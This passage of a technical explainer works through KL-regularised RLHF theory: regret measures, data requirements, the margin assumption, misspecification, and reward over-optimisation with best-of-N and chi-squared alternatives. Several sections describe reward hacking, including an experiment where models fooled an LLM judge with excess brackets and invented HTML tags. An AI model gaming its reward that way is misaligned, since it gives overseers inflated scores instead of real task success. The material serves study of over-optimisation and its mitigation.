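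The first bracket is the gap between the best score without a penalty and the best score with one. It is at most β log(1/π_ref(y*)), by the same comparison that bounds the shortfall. Zhang gives a version for responses built step by step, βH log(1/p), where H is the largest number of remaining steps and p is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any available step. Dropping the last term, which is never positive, leaves

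ordinary regret ≤ regularised regret + β log(1/π_ref(y*)).

When both β and the regularised regret are 0.01, the ordinary regret in the crash example is therefore at most 0.04. At β = 1, this second bound is at least 3.00, which is too large to be informative, so the version with the square root is the useful one.

Adding up the conversion over T rounds shows that if the total regularised regret is G, the total ordinary regret differs from T times the shortfall by at most R√(TG/(2β)). With T = 1,000, β = 1 and G = 10, the total ordinary regret lies between 1,048 and 1,330. If G grows like log T, this margin grows more slowly than T. So at a fixed β, a learner with logarithmic regularised regret must have linear ordinary regret whenever the shortfall is positive, however much data it collects. Reducing β can change this.

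### Which measure suits which use

Ordinary regret measures what users lose when they receive samples from the trained policy. It includes the shortfall, which affects them just as a training error does. Regularised regret is the right measure of user benefit only if a nat of divergence is worth β units of utility, for instance because the reward leaves out something that the reference policy handles well. In either case, it measures how well an algorithm has optimised the objective it was given. A developer who finds high ordinary regret and almost no regularised regret should change β or the reference policy, since further optimisation of the same objective won't help.

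Temperature-zero regret can miss the danger that a bad reward poses for sampling, and it can also overstate it. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple case in which good output is worth 0, bad outputs are worth −1, and a flawed judge scores the bad outputs above the good one. Suppose the judge gives bad outputs +1 and the reference policy produces them once in a thousand responses. The temperature-zero regret is then 1 at every β. At β = 1, the trained policy returns a bad output 0.3% of the time and its regularised regret is 0.003. At β = 0.1, it returns one 96% of the time and its regularised regret is 1.60.

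Temperature-zero regret is closer to what matters if developers use the fitted reward to select one output, which is the use Kang has in mind. But this measure assumes the selector can choose from every response the reference policy could produce, and real selectors see a limited number of candidates. With the reward (0, 1, 0.9) and N draws from the reference policy, the loss compared with selecting by true utility is as follows.

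| Number of candidates | Expected utility, true utilities | Expected utility, fitted reward | Loss from misranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With four candidates, C is usually absent, so the wrong ranking does little harm. With 100, the loss is nearly the full unit predicted by temperature-zero regret. For a selector with a small sample, comparator regret measured against best-of-N under the true utilities is more informative, because it separates the loss caused by the reward's mistakes from the loss caused by having too few candidates. The latter is 1.05 with four draws, even when the ranking is perfect.

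## How much data does it take to reach each target?

The choice of regret also determines how much data a guarantee requires. Reducing regularised regret to ε takes about 1/ε comparisons at a fixed β, while reducing ordinary regret to ε takes about 1/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, that is about 100 comparisons versus 10,000, ignoring constants that can be large. For a learner that collects feedback as it goes, total regularised regret after T rounds can grow like log T, while total ordinary regret grows like √T in the worst case.

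### Why the penalty squares the error

Suppose training returns the exact tilt of a fitted reward that differs from the true one by e(y). When the errors are small compared with β,

regularised regret ≈ Var(e)/(2β),

where the variance is over the responses of the tilted policy. The square appears because J is flat at its peak. A small move away from the tilted policy changes expected utility and the penalty by amounts that cancel to first order. The remaining loss is proportional to the square of the move, and the move is proportional to the error.

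The table shows this for the crash example at β = 1, when the fitted reward scores C, the working fix, too low.

| Error in C's score | Regularised regret of the tilt | Expected utility lost relative to the true tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0113 | 0.089 |
| 0.2 | 0.0031 | 0.047 |
| 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0.024 |

Halving the error roughly halves the lost utility but cuts the regularised regret to about a quarter.

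The squaring stops once errors are large relative to β. Take two responses that are equally probable under the reference policy, with utilities that differ by Δ, and a fitted reward that swaps their scores. The regularised regret of its tilt is exactly

Δ × tanh(Δ/(2β)).

This regret is about Δ²/(2β) when Δ is much smaller than β, and about Δ when Δ is much larger. With Δ = 0.1, it is 0.005 at β = 1, 0.046 at β = 0.1 and 0.100 at β = 0.01. A system that always returned the wrong response would have an ordinary regret of 0.1, so the two measures agree when the penalty is weak enough.

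The rates follow from how fast estimates improve. An estimate from n comparisons typically has an error of order 1/√n. If regret is proportional to the error, reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε² comparisons, and if it is proportional to the squared error, about 1/ε. Online, regret adds up over T rounds. The total is about 2√T if the regret in round t is 1/√t, and about log T if it is 1/t. After a million rounds, these totals are about 2,000 and 14.

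### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

Early guarantees for the penalised objective did not show this saving. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* lists a 2024 result by Xiong and colleagues that needs about d²/ε² comparisons when the reward is linear in d features, even though the result measures regularised regret. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) attribute such rates to proof techniques that were borrowed from ordinary bandit problems and do not use the curvature of J.

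Their own method samples in two stages and needs about

max(η²D², η/ε) × log N

comparisons, where η = 1/β and N is roughly the number of distinguishable rewards in the class that the learner fits. The true reward must belong to that class, an assumption called realisability. The coverage coefficient D² measures how well the reference policy's responses test the candidate rewards. It is the largest possible ratio of two candidates' squared disagreement on a single response to their average squared disagreement over the reference policy's responses.

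D² can be very large. If people gave scores instead of comparisons and the class contained every possible reward for the crash prompt, two candidate rewards could differ only on C, so D² would be 1/0.05 = 20. Adding the gibberish response D, with a reference probability of one in a trillion, raises D² to a trillion. The 1/ε rate applies only when ε is below 1/(ηD²), which for this class is far smaller than any practical accuracy. D² is much smaller for a class that generalises between responses. For a linear reward with d features, a suitable reference policy brings D² down to about d.

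Qingyue Zhao and colleagues (2025) weakened the coverage requirement. According to Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, that result keeps the 1/ε rate for a fixed dataset but requires only that the reference policy cover the tilted policy's responses. In the crash example with scores, this replaces the largest ratio with the average ratio over the tilted policy's responses. At β = 1 the average is 6.4, and adding the gibberish raises it only to 6.9, because the tilted policy hardly ever returns the gibberish.

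The privacy paper also compares the two measures when each label is flipped at random with a known probability f to protect the person who gave it. Its regularised bound falls like 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, and the unregularised bound it cites falls like 1/√n. Flipping labels leaves these rates unchanged but multiplies the effective number of comparisons by (1 − 2f)², so if a quarter of the labels are flipped, reaching the same bound takes four times as many comparisons.

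A further problem in online learning is that the learner's current policy determines which responses get feedback. The usual remedy is optimism, which adds a bonus to the scores of poorly tested responses so that the learner tries them. Pessimism, the counterpart for fixed datasets, lowers those scores. In 2025, Heyang Zhao and colleagues used optimism and direct observation of rewards to obtain the first logarithmic bound, which is of order η d_E log N log T. The eluder dimension d_E measures how long a learner can keep meeting responses on which reward functions that fit its past data still disagree.

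Wu and colleagues showed that the bonus is unnecessary. Their greedy method fits a reward to all the comparisons so far and samples from its tilt, without adjusting the estimates. In an ordinary bandit problem this can fail badly, because a good option that looks bad early may never be tried again. But with rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate tilt gives each response between exp(−η) and exp(η) times its reference probability. At η = 1, a response that starts at 0.05 stays between 0.018 and 0.136, so the method keeps getting feedback on it. In their simulations, greedy sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

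The guarantee weakens quickly as the penalty weakens. For the Bradley–Terry model, the bound is of order

η exp(2η) d_E log(NT).

The factor η exp(2η) is 7.4 at η = 1, about 110,000 at η = 5 and nearly 5 billion at η = 10. The rewards used by Ziegler and colleagues have variance 1, so they must span at least 2 units. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 makes η at least 20 for their β of 0.1, and the factor is then at least 4.7 × 10^18. A bound that large on total regret guarantees nothing for a realistic number of comparisons. The exponential may come from the proof, because no matching lower bound shows that greedy sampling has regret this large. Still, the theorem's guarantee is much more useful for strong penalties than for the weaker ones developers have used.

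The fast rate does not depend on the exponential form of the tilt. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, studied preferences that can be cyclic, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They proved that with any strongly convex penalty (one that curves by at least a fixed amount in every direction), a greedy policy's regret is at most proportional to the squared estimation error. Without strong convexity, their argument gives only a bound linear in the error. This is good evidence that the faster rate comes from curvature.

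### Two regimes for K actions

The data requirement is clearest in a bandit problem with one prompt, K possible responses and rewards between 0 and 1, where the learner sees noisy scores instead of comparisons. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* analyses an optimistic method for this problem. In each round, the method averages each response's past scores, adds a bonus that shrinks as that response is tried more often, and samples from the reference policy tilted by the resulting estimates.

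With high probability, the total regularised regret is at most about η times the sum of the squared errors. After a response has had k trials, the squared error of its average is about 1/k. Adding 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on gives about log T for each response, or K log T for all of them. Making the guarantee hold with high probability adds another logarithm, so the bound when η ≤ √(T/K) is

total regularised regret of order ηK log²T.

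No algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its regret is at least of order ηK log(T/(η²K)), which is roughly ηK log T when η is well below √(T/K). When η is above √(T/K), the upper and lower bounds are both of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, and don't depend on η.

The threshold comes from the smallest reward difference that the learner can reliably detect, which is about √(K/T) after T rounds with K responses. If β is larger than √(K/T), the loss from confusing two responses this close is about the square of their reward difference, divided by β. If β is smaller, the tilt puts nearly all its probability on the response with the higher score, and the loss from a mistake is about the full difference. The swapped pair followed the same pattern.

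With K = 4 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the threshold is η = 500. Ignoring constants, the lower bound is 184 at η = 5, 515 at η = 20 and 1,288 at η = 100, compared with 2,000 for penalties weaker than the threshold. The paper's simulations used the same K and T, with a uniform reference policy, and recorded the worst regret over a range of reward gaps. Without a penalty, regret grew like √T after the first 100 rounds. Adding a penalty slowed the growth over time, and a stronger penalty slowed it more.

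Only regularised regret grows this slowly. At a fixed β, the shortfall still recurs in every round, however well the learner has estimated the rewards.

### Why the faster rate is not a free gain

Suppose a developer wants ordinary regret of at most ε. Ordinary regret is at most the regularised regret plus β log(1/q), where q is the reference probability of a best response. To keep the second part within ε/2, the bound requires

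η ≥ 2 log(1/q)/ε.

Regularised learning takes about η/ε comparisons, which at this η is about log(1/q)/ε², so the saving disappears. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same structure. For small ε and η above 4, any algorithm needs at least of order min(η/ε, 1/ε²) × log N rounds on some problem, and 1/ε² is the smaller term once η exceeds 1/ε.

The same happens in online learning. With a uniform reference over K responses, the total shortfall over T rounds is at most (T log K)/η, while total regularised regret is about ηK log T. Choosing η to minimise their sum returns total ordinary regret to about √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The bound for greedy sampling is far worse, because setting η near 1/ε turns its factor of exp(2η) into about exp(2/ε).

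Older results support this: researchers had analysed algorithms with KL penalties but scored them on unpenalised reward, and their guarantees stayed at 1/ε². The fast rate came from including the penalty in the score as well as in the algorithm.

However, the 1/ε² data requirement is a worst case, and the crash example needs less data. C beats B by a full unit, so the shortfall shrinks exponentially as η grows. The table splits the allowed regret evenly between the shortfall and learning error. It gives η/ε without constants, where ε here is the half allotted to learning error.

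| Ordinary regret allowed | η required by the general bound | Resulting η/ε | η the example needs | Resulting η/ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 1,200 | 4.6 | 92 |
| 0.01 | 600 | 120,000 | 6.9 | 1,400 |

Ten times the accuracy takes 100 times the data under the general bound, but only about 15 times in the example. The full 100-fold increase is needed when the best response is better than the others by an amount comparable to ε, so that only a very weak penalty will separate them.

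### Learning only which response is best

Kang's preprint relies more directly on a clear gap between responses. It measures temperature-zero regret, the utility lost by returning the response that the fitted reward ranks first, and doesn't require recovering the right probabilities. Its theorems assume that the true reward is in the fitted class and that the class is compact, which excludes unbounded rewards. They also assume a margin, meaning that under every reward in the class, the best response to almost every prompt is unique and beats the second-best by at least a fixed amount.

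With a fixed dataset of n comparisons between responses from the reference policy, expected temperature-zero regret is then at most a constant times exp(−cn), so reducing it to ε takes about log(1/ε) comparisons instead of 1/ε. In the online version, which samples both responses from the current tilted policy, total temperature-zero regret stays bounded however long learning continues. Both results also hold for DPO if it is optimised exactly over the corresponding class of policies.

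The margin makes the probability of error fall exponentially with the number of choices collected, for two reasons. First, the margin keeps mistakes from being arbitrarily small, so any reward that ranks the wrong response first on a meaningful share of prompts must fit people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount γ. Second, the probability that a random sample of choices fails to show this difference falls exponentially with the size of the sample, just as a biased coin becomes less likely to give a misleading majority the more times it is tossed.

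The constants can be very unfavourable. For pairwise comparisons and rewards between −1 and 1, Kang's proof gives c = γ²/928. If γ = 0.1, reducing the bound by a factor of e takes about 93,000 more comparisons. In the online proof, accounting for responses that the current policy rarely samples multiplies this number by about 3,000 at η = 1 and by 26 billion at η = 3.

### How much the margin assumption carries

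Suppose people compare two responses n times under the Bradley–Terry model with s = 1, and the developer keeps the one that wins the majority vote. For a small utility gap Δ, the probability of keeping the response with lower utility is at most about exp(−nΔ²/8). Without a margin, Δ can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no fixed number of comparisons keeps this bound low for every pair.

| Utility gap | Comparisons that suffice for a 1% chance of error |
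|---|---|
| 1 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 3,700 |
| 0.01 | 370,000 |

For any fixed gap, the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons n, at a rate that depends on the square of the gap. If the gap can be anything, the most harmful one for a given n is about 2/√n, small enough for the vote to get wrong and large enough for the error to matter. The expected loss at that gap is of order 1/√n, so reducing the loss to ε again takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. The whole improvement over the ordinary rate therefore comes from the margin assumption.

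Kang defends the margin as a way to limit the analysis to responses that differ enough to affect behaviour, since people can hardly tell near-equals apart. This is reasonable for a short list of distinct answers. But a language model's possible responses include many paraphrases, and two equally good wordings of the working fix violate the assumption. Grouping paraphrases would remove the exact ties, but the margin would then depend on the grouping as well as on people's preferences.

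A harder problem is that the margin must hold for every reward in the fitted class. If a reward puts its top response ahead by at least Δ, changing every score by less than Δ/2 leaves that response on top. So if a series of such small changes, all within the class, connects any two of its rewards, then every reward in the class has the same top response for almost every prompt, and comparisons provide no information about which response is best. This applies to a typical reward model, because its weights can vary continuously. The theorems are informative only for classes that fall into separate clusters, such as a finite list of candidate rewards.

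The exponential rate may hold under a weaker assumption. In the majority vote, the rate depends only on the true gap, and we don't have to rule out other gaps beforehand. Well-behaved reward models probably show something similar when the true reward has a clear margin, but Kang's theorems do not establish this.

### What the simulation tests

Kang's simulation is a case of this kind, with a clear margin in the true reward and none across the class. It uses six responses, five-dimensional prompts and a reward that is linear in the features of each. The reference policy is uniform. Kang searched candidate problems for one whose best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. The 47th qualified, with a smallest gap of 0.27 and an average of 1.90. The fitted class violates the margin condition because it includes a reward that scores every response equally. The fitting procedure is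 also numerical, whereas the theorems assume an exact optimum. Kang therefore presents the results as an illustration.

In 50 online runs at each of η = 1, 2 and 3, temperature-zero regret fell to almost zero well before round 100, and the cumulative regret curves flattened. This is far better than one would expect from the constants in the proof. The matching DPO curves replot the same runs, so they add no evidence.

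The offline experiment used 200 datasets. Kang fitted two curves to the average regret between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, and measured the fit on a logarithmic scale. Exponential decay gave an R² of 0.875, against 0.656 for decay proportional to 1/n. This test somewhat favours the exponential curve, which has two free parameters while the 1/n curve has one. Testing the exponential against a power law with a free exponent would have been fairer.

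Most of the learning was also over before the fitted range began. The exponential curve gives a regret of about 0.0001 at 100 comparisons. Each mistake has a regret of at least 0.27, so the fitted reward then led to the wrong choice on at most about one prompt in 2,400. By 1,000 comparisons the curve implies no more than about 18 mistakes in 3.3 million evaluations across all the runs, so the shape of the tail depends on very few errors.

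The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that a few hundred comparisons identify the best response almost everywhere when there are six equally accessible responses and a known large gap. It cannot show how regret behaves without a margin, because Kang selected the problem for having one. It also doesn't test rare responses, which are the main difficulty in the crash example. The reported runs measure only temperature-zero regret, so they do not directly show the tilted policy improving after the ranking has settled.

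### When no reward in the class is right

All the rates so far assume that the true reward is in the fitted class. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption. They let ζ be the smallest error that any reward in the class can guarantee on every prompt and response. With an optimistic method that allows for ζ in its bonus, total regularised regret is at most of order

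η [d_E log(NT) + Tζ²].

The first term is the familiar logarithmic one. The second grows linearly with the number of rounds, because more data cannot remove an error built into the class. At η = 1 and ζ = 0.1, it allows a regret of about 0.01 per round indefinitely, ignoring constants. The error is squared, as random estimation errors are, so a slightly wrong class adds little regret at a moderate η.

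The protection is weaker for ordinary regret, because reducing β to shrink the shortfall raises η, which increases the misspecification term. Balancing β log(1/q) against ηζ² gives a guarantee of about 2ζ√(log(1/q)) per round, which is proportional to ζ instead of ζ². In the crash example with ζ = 0.1, the guarantee is about 0.35 per round, regardless of how many rounds the learner has.

Temperature-zero regret could in principle fall below this floor. If the best response's true reward exceeds every other response's by more than 2ζ, any reward function within ζ of the truth everywhere ranks that response first. But maximum likelihood is not guaranteed to select such a function from a class that omits the true one, and Kang's theorems do not cover this case.

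Hong and colleagues also analyse decisions taken in H steps, as when a model writes token by token. There the misspecification term grows with H³, so small errors could matter much more for long responses, although no lower bound shows that this growth is unavoidable. They assume that feedback comes as scores and that the noise has no extreme outliers, and they leave feedback from comparisons to future work. Their main guarantees also require knowing ζ. When it is unknown, they suggest running the method with several guesses and selecting among them, which adds some regret.

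## What changes when the reward is only an estimate?

If the reward is correct, the KL penalty only reduces utility. In practice, developers have an estimate, r̂, and a response may score highest because r̂ overrates it. Labelers mostly compare responses that the reference policy often produces, so most of the evidence for r̂ comes from those responses. A policy that the penalty keeps close to the reference policy may therefore have higher true utility than the policy that maximises r̂, which gives the penalty a different justification.

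### A false fix

We can add a response F to the crash example. It silences the error message but leaves the program writing corrupted files, so its utility is −1. The reference policy produces F once in a thousand responses, which lowers A's probability to 0.699. The reward model scores A, B and C correctly but scores F as an excellent fix, giving it 3, one more than C.

The comparisons are unlikely to expose the mistake, because F appears in only about two of every 1,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy for labelers to judge. The table shows what the exact tilt of r̂ returns.

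| β | A | B | C | F | Expected fitted reward | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.699 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.395 | 0.384 | 0.209 | 0.011 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.123 | 0.325 | 0.481 | 0.071 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| 0.43 | 0.073 | 0.267 | 0.547 | 0.112 | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.569 | 0.319 | 2.20 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.250 | 0.742 | 2.73 | −0.23 |
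| near zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

The fitted reward rises all the way down the table, but true utility rises only until β is about 0.43 and then falls. This pattern is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

With a fitted reward r̂, expected utility grows with 1/β at a rate equal to the covariance between true utility and r̂ under the current policy. If the reward were correct, this rate would be the variance of utility. The covariance is +0.32 at the reference policy, because r̂ is accurate for almost everything that policy returns. At β = 0.2 it is −0.58, because the policy returns mostly C or F, which r̂ ranks in the wrong order.

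A training experiment shows both sides of the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some runs a program checked the answers. In others a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded them, with the correct answer in front of it. (Both versions also involved formatting requirements.)

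| Test accuracy | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With the program as the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge as the reward, the larger model's performance collapsed without the penalty. The unpenalised models had learned to confuse the judge by adding excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.5B figures appear to come from single runs, so the size of the collapse is uncertain, but the pattern is consistent with the penalty being useful mainly against errors in the reward.

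### How over-optimisation was first measured

The standard reference is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). True human utility is hard to measure at scale, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and then optimised against the proxies. Aouad and colleagues summarise the main result as gold reward first rising like √K, where K is the divergence from the reference policy in nats, and then declining. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Ackermann and colleagues cite the same work for the observation that a KL penalty slows training and may not improve performance.

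In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues returned to the question about data. Their gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter model, and their proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. To evaluate the proxies, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-N with each proxy, and recorded the highest gold reward that its selected responses reached at any N.

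Their theory treats the problem as picking the best of many random draws. Responses have independent gold rewards from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward. Then no method that uses M comparisons and K nats can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit is that a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average of a normal variable by at most σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM can answer the prompt. The largest of n normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log n), so choosing the best of these responses gains at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Nothing is known about the remaining responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average.

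If p = 1, the data limit is 3.8σ at 600 comparisons and 5.2σ at 300,000, so 500 times the data raises it by only 37%. The theory also suggests that the budget K should grow like log(pM), which allows about 2.3 more nats each time the data grow tenfold.

For the 0.6B proxy, a curve in √(log M) fitted the peaks with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The result also held for exponential tilting, approximated by reweighting the sampled responses. This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but much weaker evidence for the square root, because plain log M scored 0.990 and a significance test did not distinguish them. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better for this proxy, but the tests on the larger proxies with noiseless labels favoured the square root.

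The theorem explains a plateau but not a decline. In its construction, the proxy is the average of the gold reward given the data, and maximising that average cannot reduce expected gold reward. Such an estimator would have pulled F's score towards the mean for lack of evidence. Over-optimisation therefore requires scores that are not adjusted for uncertainty, as is typical of a single network fitted by maximum likelihood. The peaks also overstate what is achievable in practice, because finding them required the gold reward.

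### What coverage lets through

Theoretical work usually measures a reward model's quality by its mean squared error, ε², over the reference policy's responses. In the example, ε² is 0.001 × 4² = 0.016, so the root-mean-square error is about 0.13, which looks harmless.

Errors transfer to another policy π according to its coverage coefficient C(π), the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) already used for comparators. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

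average size of the error under π ≤ √(C(π) × ε²).

For a policy that always answers C, the coefficient is 20 and the bound is 0.57. A response with reference probability p contributes p times its squared error to ε², so its error can be as large as ε/√p. This limit is also 0.57 for a response as rare as C, but it rises to 126 for one with probability one in a million.

The lower bound that Huang and colleagues prove for every method has the same form. For any algorithm and any attainable C of at least 16, there is a true reward, a reward model with error ε² and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most C for which the algorithm's regret is at least

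¼√(C × ε²).

Intuitively, a rare response may deserve its high score or the score may be a mistake, and the same reward model can be consistent with both. A method loses by returning the response if the score is wrong, or by avoiding it if the score is right. More computation doesn't help because it doesn't supply the missing information about the true reward. However, the bound describes the worst case, and results can be better when the reward model's errors are less harmful.

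### Best-of-N with a faulty reward

Best-of-N, which approximates the tilt in some settings, also over-optimises. In the example it returns F whenever F is among the candidates.

| N | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 1.52 |
| 56 | 1.78 |
| 256 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 4,096 | −0.95 |

More draws are more likely to include C, which is rare, but they are also more likely to include F, which is rarer. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most of order

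R × C log(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²),

where rewards lie between 0 and R. The first term is the loss from not having drawn a good enough candidate. The second is the loss from the reward model's errors, and it grows because N draws can make a rare response up to N times as probable. They also construct problems on which the regret really does grow like √(N × ε²), up to logarithmic factors.

Even with the best choice of N, best-of-N may not reach the lower bound on regret. Its worst-case regret is of order ε^(2/3), compared with ε for the best possible method. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The gap arises because N controls both how hard the method searches and how much it relies on the reward model.

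The exception is when the comparator's largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) is about the same as its average. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is then close to optimal. A comparator that always returns one response satisfies this condition, which is why best-of-56 does so well in the example.

### Why a χ² penalty is stricter

The method that Huang and colleagues propose replaces the KL divergence with the χ² divergence, which is ½(C(π) − 1). The penalty is therefore on the quantity that determines how far errors transfer. The optimal policy is

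π_ref(y) × max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A response's probability now grows linearly with its fitted reward instead of exponentially, and responses scored below λ disappear.

The χ² penalty increases much faster than the KL penalty as a response becomes rarer under the reference. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.1 to a response that the reference produces once in a thousand times. That response adds 0.1 × log 100 = 0.46 to the KL divergence and about 5 to the χ² divergence. If the reference produces it once in a million times, the figures are 1.15 and about 5,000. Making the response a thousand times rarer therefore multiplies its KL contribution by 2.5 and its χ² contribution by a thousand. The error that ε² allows on the response grows by a factor of 32, so the KL penalty grows more slowly than the allowed error.

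The next table gives each method its best setting in the example.

| Method | C | F | Expected utility | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt, β = 0.43 | 0.547 | 0.112 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 18.8 |
| Best-of-56 | 0.892 | 0.054 | 1.78 | 2.71 | 18.9 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.052 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 1.88 | 2.98 | 20.0 |

The tilt is the closest to the reference in KL divergence. All three are about equally far from it in coverage coefficient, but two-thirds of the tilt's coefficient comes from F. The tilt needs a small β to suppress A and B, but a small β also multiplies F's advantage over C. If the tilt had the same KL divergence as best-of-56, its expected utility would be only about 1.07.

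This example favours the χ² penalty because its only rare response, F, is one that r̂ overrates. If F deserved its score of 3, the penalty would hold back a real improvement. The penalty also doesn't prevent the error at every setting, since at β = 0.001 it too returns F every time.

*InferenceTimePessimism*, as Huang and colleagues call their method, needs no training. It draws N responses from the reference policy and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through a second set of draws, accepts each with a probability proportional to (r̂ − λ)/β (or never, if that is negative), and returns the first accepted response. Its regret is at most of order

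√(C × ε²) + βC + ε²/β.

Setting β = √(ε²/C) makes all three terms the same size, and their total then matches the lower bound up to a constant. In the example, this rule gives β = 0.028 and an expected utility of 1.84. Once N is large enough, the bound no longer depends on it, so extra draws cannot push the regret above the bound. The linear form also lets rejection sampling use fewer draws, roughly R/β for the χ² policy compared with exp(R/β) for the KL tilt. When R/β = 10, that is 10 draws compared with 22,000.

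They tested it on GSM8K, among other tasks, with four public reward models. The table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, when both methods could use up to 8,192 draws.

| Reward model | Size | χ² method | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4B | 0.9 | −5.6 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2B | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3B | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| ARMO-RM | 7B | 12.4 | 13.1 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N gave worse answers than the base model, but the χ² method did not. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did slightly better than the χ² method, though the differences are within the reported uncertainty. The comparison favours the χ² method because the researchers chose its best β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suggest that the gaps are small because answers are either right or wrong, which makes the average and maximum versions of coverage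 equal for an ideal policy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea during training in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Standard guarantees for PPO and DPO depend on how well the data cover every policy the method might return, including bad ones. To get a guarantee that depends only on coverage of the policy one hopes to match, Huang and colleagues replace log(π/π_ref) in the DPO loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and limit how large the resulting reward differences can be.

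Raising F from 0.001 to 0.112 increases DPO's term to 4.7 and the new loss's term to 117. At the same β, the new loss would move F that far only if the comparisons implied a far larger reward for it than DPO would need.

### Heavy and light tails

Coverage bounds use the mean squared error. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), instead analyses the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can have a very high fitted reward and a tiny KL divergence from the reference without any gain in utility.

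Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy, and that errors are unrelated to utility. A policy follows the reference 99% of the time and otherwise draws from the responses with an error above 1,000. Those responses have a total reference probability of one in a billion, so the policy's divergence from the reference is at most 0.01 × log(10⁹) = 0.21 nats. Their average error is 1,500, so the average fitted reward rises by about 15, while expected utility does not change.

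More extreme versions of the trick also work better. With a threshold of one million and a probability of 0.001, the fitted reward rises by about 1,500 and the divergence is at most 0.04 nats. No fixed β prevents this, because J grows without limit. A χ² penalty would prevent it. The first of these policies has a χ² divergence of about 50,000, so the penalty would outweigh its gain of 15 unless β were tiny.

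The light-tailed case is much more favourable. Let r̂ = u + e, where the error e is independent of u under the reference policy and the average of exp(e/β) is finite. The tilt multiplies each reference probability by exp(u/β) × exp(e/β), and independence means the second factor has no effect on the distribution of utilities. Tilting by r̂ therefore gives exactly the same expected utility as tilting by u, and this expected utility approaches the maximum as β shrinks.

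The errors still increase the divergence. In the original three-response example, suppose each response has a vast number of wordings whose errors are normal with standard deviation 0.5. At β = 0.2, expected utility is 1.97, the same as without errors, but the divergence rises from 2.79 to 5.9 nats and the fitted reward overstates utility by 1.25.

This argument depends heavily on independence. F's error is bounded, so it has no heavy tail, but the tilt still fails because the error falls on a bad response. Real reward models also produce finite scores, so an infinitely heavy tail is an idealisation. The practical question is whether a few rare, overrated responses dominate the average of exp(r̂/β). In the false-fix example at β = 0.2, F accounts for 74% of that average.

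### Repairing the reward or changing the training

Envelope sampling tries to find responses like F before training concentrates on them. Dandapanthula and colleagues suppose that a developer has a cheap judge and can afford a few expert labels with which to correct it. They show that the regularised regret after correction is at most

(1/(2β)) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error,

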